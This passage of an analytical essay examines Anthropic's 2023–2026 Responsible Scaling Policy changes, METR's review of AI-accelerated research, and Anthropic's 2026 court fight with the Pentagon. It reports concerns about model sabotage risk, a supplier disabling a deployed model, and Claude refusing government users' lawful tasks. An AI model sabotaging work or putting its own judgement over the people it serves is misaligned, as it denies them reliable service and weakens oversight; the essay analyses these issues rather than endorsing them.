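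| 3.4 | July 2026 | It revises the research threshold again, and shows full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 2.0 also widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This turned an exception for emergencies into one for ordinary competition. The wider exception was in place for 16 months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

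Anthropic had a plausible reason for most of these changes. It said that testing every three months had forced its staff to rush. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it broke the letter of the first version in small ways: one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that wanted only to look good could have kept quiet about this, though admitting to a three-day delay does a company little harm.

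In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first had to apply the standard to a model. It explained that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, so a few employees capable of theft added little risk. That may well be correct, but a company that couldn't meet its own requirement in time would have made the same change, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the real reason.

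The policy did affect what Anthropic built. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had made it develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California and New York later passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish such frameworks. An unenforceable promise can therefore be useful while its maker intends to keep it.

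### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even without that obligation. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

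Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safety measures into those Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop thieves working for a government went from a requirement for future models to a recommendation for the industry.

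Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls public but not binding, and grades its own progress. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it sells and some it uses internally. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous.

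An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an assessment, subject to confidentiality rules.

Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. In the current text, these are:

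- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

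These promises don't require a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, or where Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. This is probably the most likely situation, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that companies will cut the most corners in it. Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful or it has a clear lead.

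### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that the risk to the world depends on every developer. It said that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic added that some of the safeguards it would eventually need may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable governments was not currently possible.

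Anthropic had also found thresholds harder to use than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and evidence this unclear was unlikely to persuade anyone.

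Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, defended the change more broadly. He argued that nobody knows enough to choose binding commitments years in advance, so a company that makes them will end up bound to some bad ones. Such commitments can also distort the company's judgement, because if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a pause, staff have a reason to find that it hasn't. He said that strong political will to slow AI down might have changed his view, but he didn't see any.

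### Promise, breach and justification

In the argument that followed, people conflated three questions: whether Anthropic had made a promise, whether it had broken one, and whether it was right to change its policy. Those who agree on one question often disagree on another.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its employee Drake Thomas noted that no version had defined "commitment". But staff had spoken of the policy in stronger terms. When a critic complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. These and other exchanges appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

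Habryka is a critic recalling private conversations, so his account alone might not be enough. But Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the company and many of its employees had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself. He had little to gain from admitting this, so his account is better evidence than Habryka's. By presenting the commitments as so firm, Anthropic had made a promise by ordinary standards.

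Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment before reaching the levels at which it expected to have trouble keeping it, so on a literal reading it did not break the promise. But a commitment offers little protection if it can be withdrawn when it is about to be tested. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped with recruitment, but said that the aim had been to make such commitments easier to turn into law. He also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. If so, outsiders went on relying on the pause commitment for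 13 months after people inside the company had begun to consider replacing it.

Habryka nevertheless thinks that Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, but he also thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still face consequences. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the policy later. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic's alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the commitment and use its exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with more reporting to either.

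The main objections concern what the change may lead to. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without a preset threshold, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Other companies may weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment because keeping it might have put the company at too great a disadvantage while rivals raced ahead, and any later promise that matters is likely to become a disadvantage in the same circumstances. Anthropic also had only its reputation to lose, unlike the firm in the earlier example, whose pause was backed by a bond. Mowshowitz suggests reading "committed" as "intending" in the company's statements, which seems a fair rule for any developer that can rewrite its policy by itself.

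### Rivals' exceptions

Other developers' frameworks have similar exceptions. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles Anthropic's policy between 2024 and 2026, which also started from strong safeguards but allowed exceptions. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

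Each exception is reasonable by itself, but together they could lead Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to relax their safeguards at the same time if another company released a dangerous model without any. Each would then have even stronger evidence that its rivals were careless. Each would also be judging whether a rival's safeguards were good enough, usually without being able to inspect them. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is therefore valuable, because it would at least warn the public that this was happening.

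None of these companies has promised to pause regardless of its rivals, so Anthropic's retreat in 2026 brought it closer to the others and didn't make it the least careful. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they were punishing OpenAI, which the reader accused of laughing at the idea of safety. Judging companies only by broken promises would favor those that promise little, so it makes sense to ask how much each one promised as well.

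### What companies ask legislators for

If the pause commitment failed because rivals wouldn't join in, the obvious remedy is a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that Anthropic, by its own logic, should have been pushing harder for one. Lobbying is a useful check on public statements because a company that wants to be careful but fears its competitors should welcome rules that apply to everyone.

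OpenAI's record shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company's conduct matches its promises. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. The two positions are consistent. But the California bill was close to becoming law and Congress wasn't close to creating a licensing agency, so OpenAI could support the agency without facing new obligations soon.

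Anthropic faced a similar test in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

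Six weeks later Amodei proposed federal rules on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed. He also welcomed Amodei's insistence that companies that comply with the new rules should remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness.

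The leaked draft may have been badly worded, as Anthropic said, or Anthropic may have moved towards its critics after they saw it. The essay fits both explanations. A draft a company circulates privately is usually better evidence of what it will accept than a public essay, but it may also reflect a guess about what Congress will pass. The rewritten bill should be more informative than the draft or the essay. If it lets states go further, Amodei's public position and his company's lobbying will match.

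Political spending also indicates what companies want. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. Brockman, who helps lead OpenAI, gave his own money, not the company's. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums are too large to be mere publicity, so they probably reflect real preferences about the law. They are weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because a company might pay for stricter rules either because it wants everyone to be careful or because it could meet the rules more easily than its rivals.

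### When a threshold arrived

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research became relevant sooner than most of its critics probably expected. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. If models would normally become nine times better by some measure in a year, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better in a year, which is two years' worth of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out counting cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

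From mid-August to late October, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the speedup. During those weeks, Amodei was publicly calling on the industry to slow down.

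METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

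This was a fairly serious test of the outside review that Anthropic had offered in place of a pause. METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion, which supports the company's claim to be more open. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check that reason and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but not the same as seeing the evidence.

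On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had made openness its substitute for pausing, yet it reported one of the most important findings its policy covers with little publicity.

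Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed a threshold of this kind would have needed stronger safeguards than ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to pause without them. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to do security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and submit its reports to outside review. The promise to pause would therefore have begun to matter within nine months of its withdrawal.

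At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down. Lotz reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights better and to improve alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The current policy's promises about competitors probably didn't require any of this. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development alone.

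In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Amodei argues that a six-week delay is very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had released a new model only three weeks before the announcement, can keep selling its existing models, and can end the delay whenever it likes. Companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries, and outsiders can't yet see what this delay cost. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with access like that of employees, and they might be able to find out.

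That cost determines how much the delay should improve anyone's opinion of Anthropic. The company has also kept some easier promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. The work is useful, but a developer that cared only about profit might have done it too, since it also protects the company from scandal. Suppose that 95% of trustworthy developers and 90% of the rest would keep any easy promise. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a developer is trustworthy should be only about 63% sure after it has kept ten such promises, even if each one is independent evidence. In the earlier example, admitting inspectors once moved the estimate further.

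Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes testing whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic's shares have traded for less than a month, so investors have not yet seen it face this test.

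## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the same week it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the American military could use its models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, responded by designating the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The lawsuits made much of the two sides' correspondence public, giving outsiders a rare view of an AI company and a government under pressure at the same time.

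### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

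In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

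Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy records of people's movements and use AI to turn them into profiles of millions of citizens. Anthropic knows a great deal about when Claude fails, so its view on weapons deserves some weight as technical advice, but it has no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

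Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or stop a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to obey either restriction. The restrictions could still have had some effect, because officials might have objected to a use they knew would breach the contract, and Anthropic could have sued if it found out about a breach.

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged respectful emails from December to March. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the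 restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within a week, departments including the Treasury and Veterans Affairs had cut off or suspended access to Claude. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the designation.

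### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and let it keep its own safety layer. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. After public criticism, OpenAI revised the agreement to state more explicitly that the Pentagon would not use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

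Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just taken over his customer, so his judgement deserves less weight. But the revision suggests that OpenAI's first version was less clear than the company had implied. It is also unclear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording about surveillance within days of punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on a restriction. Perhaps OpenAI's wording only restated existing law, in which case the Pentagon gave up very little. Or perhaps the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic than to the restriction. Outsiders would need to compare the full contracts to know.

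### Two laws

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Differences between the laws help explain why the courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252, from 2011 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage information technology, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
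| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Both laws require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and the government later conceded that he had no legal basis for doing so. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, government lawyers also told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor that relied on Hegseth's post would have thought the ban much wider than it was.

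### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that the 2011 law covers hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

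Lin also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The best evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the increased risk. The timing is weaker evidence. Lin stressed that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but it also came on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract.

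On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The email suggests that the Pentagon was using the designation to pressure Anthropic.

She was less persuasive when she treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a contradiction. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a department that depends on such a supplier has good reason to worry.

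### The appeals ruling

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference with military procurement during a war.

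In September two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A later dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The judges concluded that a supplier's power to shape how its model behaves could be a security risk even if the supplier had no plan to do harm.

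The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

Lin's account of the record makes the two incidents look minor. The refusal that the government kept citing happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

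But the majority's argument doesn't require a serious failure to have happened already. Soldiers need to know in advance that their equipment will work, and a well-meant refusal could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

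This reasoning could apply to any frontier developer. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what a model will do. If that makes a supplier a risk, the Pentagon can choose which suppliers to exclude, and may exclude the ones it likes least. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar worry on behalf of technology companies, which have an interest in limiting that power. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation, even though Congress's statements show that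 it had other threats in mind.

Like the public, the Pentagon had to judge a company whose intentions it couldn't see. Anthropic's open refusal should have made the Pentagon less worried about sabotage, because a saboteur would have more reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. If 1% of suppliers would sabotage a model, and 5% of those and 20% of the others would openly refuse the Pentagon's terms, then a refusal lowers the chance that the supplier is a saboteur from 1% to about 0.25%. But a refusal makes it more likely that the company will put its own values ahead of the customer's instructions, and the majority's argument fits that concern better than sabotage. The Pentagon could partly check for this without trusting Anthropic, because it and its cloud providers already tested each new model before using it.

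### Where the case stands

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

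Legal experts have been overconfident about this case. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2 March 2026) called the designation political theatre and predicted that it would not hold up in court. That was right about the California court and, so far, wrong about the D.C. Circuit. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

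Because the rulings concern different laws, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain even though Lin struck down the wider measures. By September, before the court cases had ended, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy from it again.

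### May a company restrict a government?

The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. Commentators argued about whether a company should be setting such limits at all.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders rather than company executives should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Even a restriction that almost everyone supports needs interpreting, because somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. If the supplier decides, it gains a say in military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, it is the best factual support for Luckey's view.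 Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but having to call Anthropic could still have delayed an urgent decision.

Luckey's argument could be right even though he sells to the Pentagon and competes for its money. A larger problem is that "elected leaders" includes people who may disagree with each other. Congress can restrict the president, and a president who wants to do something has an incentive to conclude that it is lawful. A clause permitting all lawful uses therefore lets the executive's own lawyers decide much of what is allowed, especially when the use is secret.

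Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, was making more of a prediction. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers say it will, a company that controls it and reserves the right to decide how the state may use it would be a rival power, which no state will tolerate. The government would use whatever force it needed to bring the company under control, regardless of which party was in office. On this view, Anthropic's leaders can't both compare their technology to the most dangerous weapons and expect the government to treat them as an ordinary software supplier.

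Thompson may be right about how states behave, but that wouldn't justify everything they do. His argument also depends on how replaceable the company is. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so in February 2026 its refusal could inconvenience the Pentagon but not disarm it. If one developer were two years ahead of the rest, it would have far more power over the Pentagon by refusing, and Thompson's argument would be stronger.

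Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, answered that a company isn't governing anyone when it refuses to sell on a customer's terms, and the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. If the government may try to destroy a company for refusing, no contract with the government is really voluntary, and every business has to worry about what officials think of it. Ball considered this a threat to the rule of law. His opinion is somewhat more persuasive than the same opinion from an opponent of the administration, because he had worked for it.

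If rulers can use AI in place of soldiers and officials, the companies that supply it may be among the few groups that could still obstruct an abuse of power by refusing to cooperate. Punishing one company for refusing encourages the others to comply. However, these companies could also obstruct legitimate orders, and nobody elected them to decide which orders are legitimate.

Wiblin and Ball's comparison with an ordinary refusal to do business isn't perfect, because Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a model that the Pentagon already used for classified work, on conditions that would continue to apply. The government said it needed to do more than cancel the Pentagon's own contract, because other contractors might still build Claude into products that the Pentagon bought. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had never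 mentioned the problem.

Much of the disagreement disappears once ending a contract is distinguished from punishing a company. Luckey's argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but no reason to forbid unrelated businesses to buy Claude. Thompson's argument might justify such a ban, since a state that feared a rival power would want to weaken it, but the government has not defended that part of Hegseth's announcement in court.

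Schneier thought the public should not assume that either Anthropic or the Pentagon was on its side. Anthropic sells AI to the military and objects to only two uses, while the Pentagon wants as much freedom as it can get. People may be tempted to treat Amodei as a guardian of civil liberties because they dislike the administration, or to assume that any lawful use is acceptable because they distrust technology companies. He would rather have enforceable public rules than hope that the more trustworthy party wins.

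The law professor Gilad Abiri has a related objection to the documents that companies write to govern their models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a long statement of principles that covers privacy and political freedom, among other things. Abiri argues that such a document, however careful, lacks democratic authority. The public did not write it or vote on it, and the company can revise it. The same is true of the two restrictions in Anthropic's contract. But Hegseth is also unelected, and he wrote the order on "any lawful use" and can revise it. His order has more authority than Anthropic's documents because he answers to an elected president and has to obey Congress, although how much more depends on whether anyone holds him to the law.

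### Who was elected, and what Congress did

Few of the people who made the decisions in this case had won an election.

| Person or body | How they got the position | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Elected | Ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| Pete Hegseth | Appointed by Trump, who can dismiss him | Set the deadline and signed the designation |
| Emil Michael | Appointed by Trump, who can dismiss him | Negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo |
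| Rita Lin | Appointed by President Biden, with life tenure | Ruled for Anthropic |
| Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao | Appointed by Trump, with life tenure | Ruled for the Pentagon |
| Karen LeCraft Henderson | Appointed by President George H. W. Bush, with life tenure | Dissented |
| Dario Amodei | Answers to Anthropic's board | Refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Congress | Elected | Wrote both laws and received notice of the designation |

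The judges' votes partly match the party of the president who appointed them, but Henderson, a Republican appointee, sided with Anthropic. Trump could dismiss Hegseth and Michael but not the judges. Before Hegseth signed the formal determination, Trump had publicly called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered agencies to drop the company. The determination is therefore poor evidence of what the Pentagon's own experts believed.

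Congress had tried to guard against this in the 2011 law by requiring the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth said in six identical letters that no such measures were available, but he didn't discuss any. Lin treated this as a breach of the law. The requirement gave her something specific to check, but it didn't stop Hegseth from acting first. A stronger rule might delay the designation of an American company until the committees had received a full explanation, except in emergencies.

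Congress could also settle the underlying dispute by deciding in law when the military may use AI to analyse data about Americans and which decisions to kill must remain with a person. Such a law would bind every supplier and every future defense secretary, unlike a company's contract or a secretary's memo. Luckey and Schneier would presumably disagree about its contents, but it would meet Luckey's demand that elected officials decide and Schneier's demand that the rules be public.

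### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with it. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had reason to make the harm sound large, but the president's threat to use his full power against it was plainly serious.

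The refusal also benefited Anthropic commercially. Claude's app topped Apple's chart of free apps within days, and Anthropic got worldwide publicity for refusing the Pentagon. Nine months later, investors bought a record amount of its shares. Anthropic's wider growth probably explains most of that investment, but the dispute clearly didn't ruin the company.

The strength of the refusal as a costly signal depends on what Anthropic expected on 26 February. It knew about Hegseth's threats and could not have known that a judge would block most of the damage a month later, so it was taking a real risk. But giving in would also have hurt the company. Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly by saying that it is more careful than its rivals, and many of those staff and customers would have felt betrayed. The same refusal from a company without that reputation would be better evidence of principle,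 because that company would have had less to lose by agreeing.

Anthropic's behaviour that week also shows why it matters what people are trusting a company to do. It dropped its pause commitment, arguing in part that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals carried on. Rivals were also willing to supply the Pentagon, yet Anthropic held out alone. One difference is that a pause would have affected its entire business, whereas the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, although Hegseth's threats put far more than that at risk. The dispute gives people some evidence that Anthropic would refuse a particular military use, but they can't infer from this that it would stop developing a dangerous model.

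The Pentagon had legitimate reasons to want an unrestricted model. It can't easily plan an operation around a tool whose supplier may object, and if every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to track dozens of private rules. It also had reason to make an example of Anthropic, since other companies were negotiating similar contracts and would notice what happened to one that refused. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. Trump and Hegseth may also have gained politically from a public fight with a company they called woke and arrogant. Wanting to use the model for all lawful purposes doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance, because a customer can reject a restriction on principle. But trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to get a model it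 could rely on.

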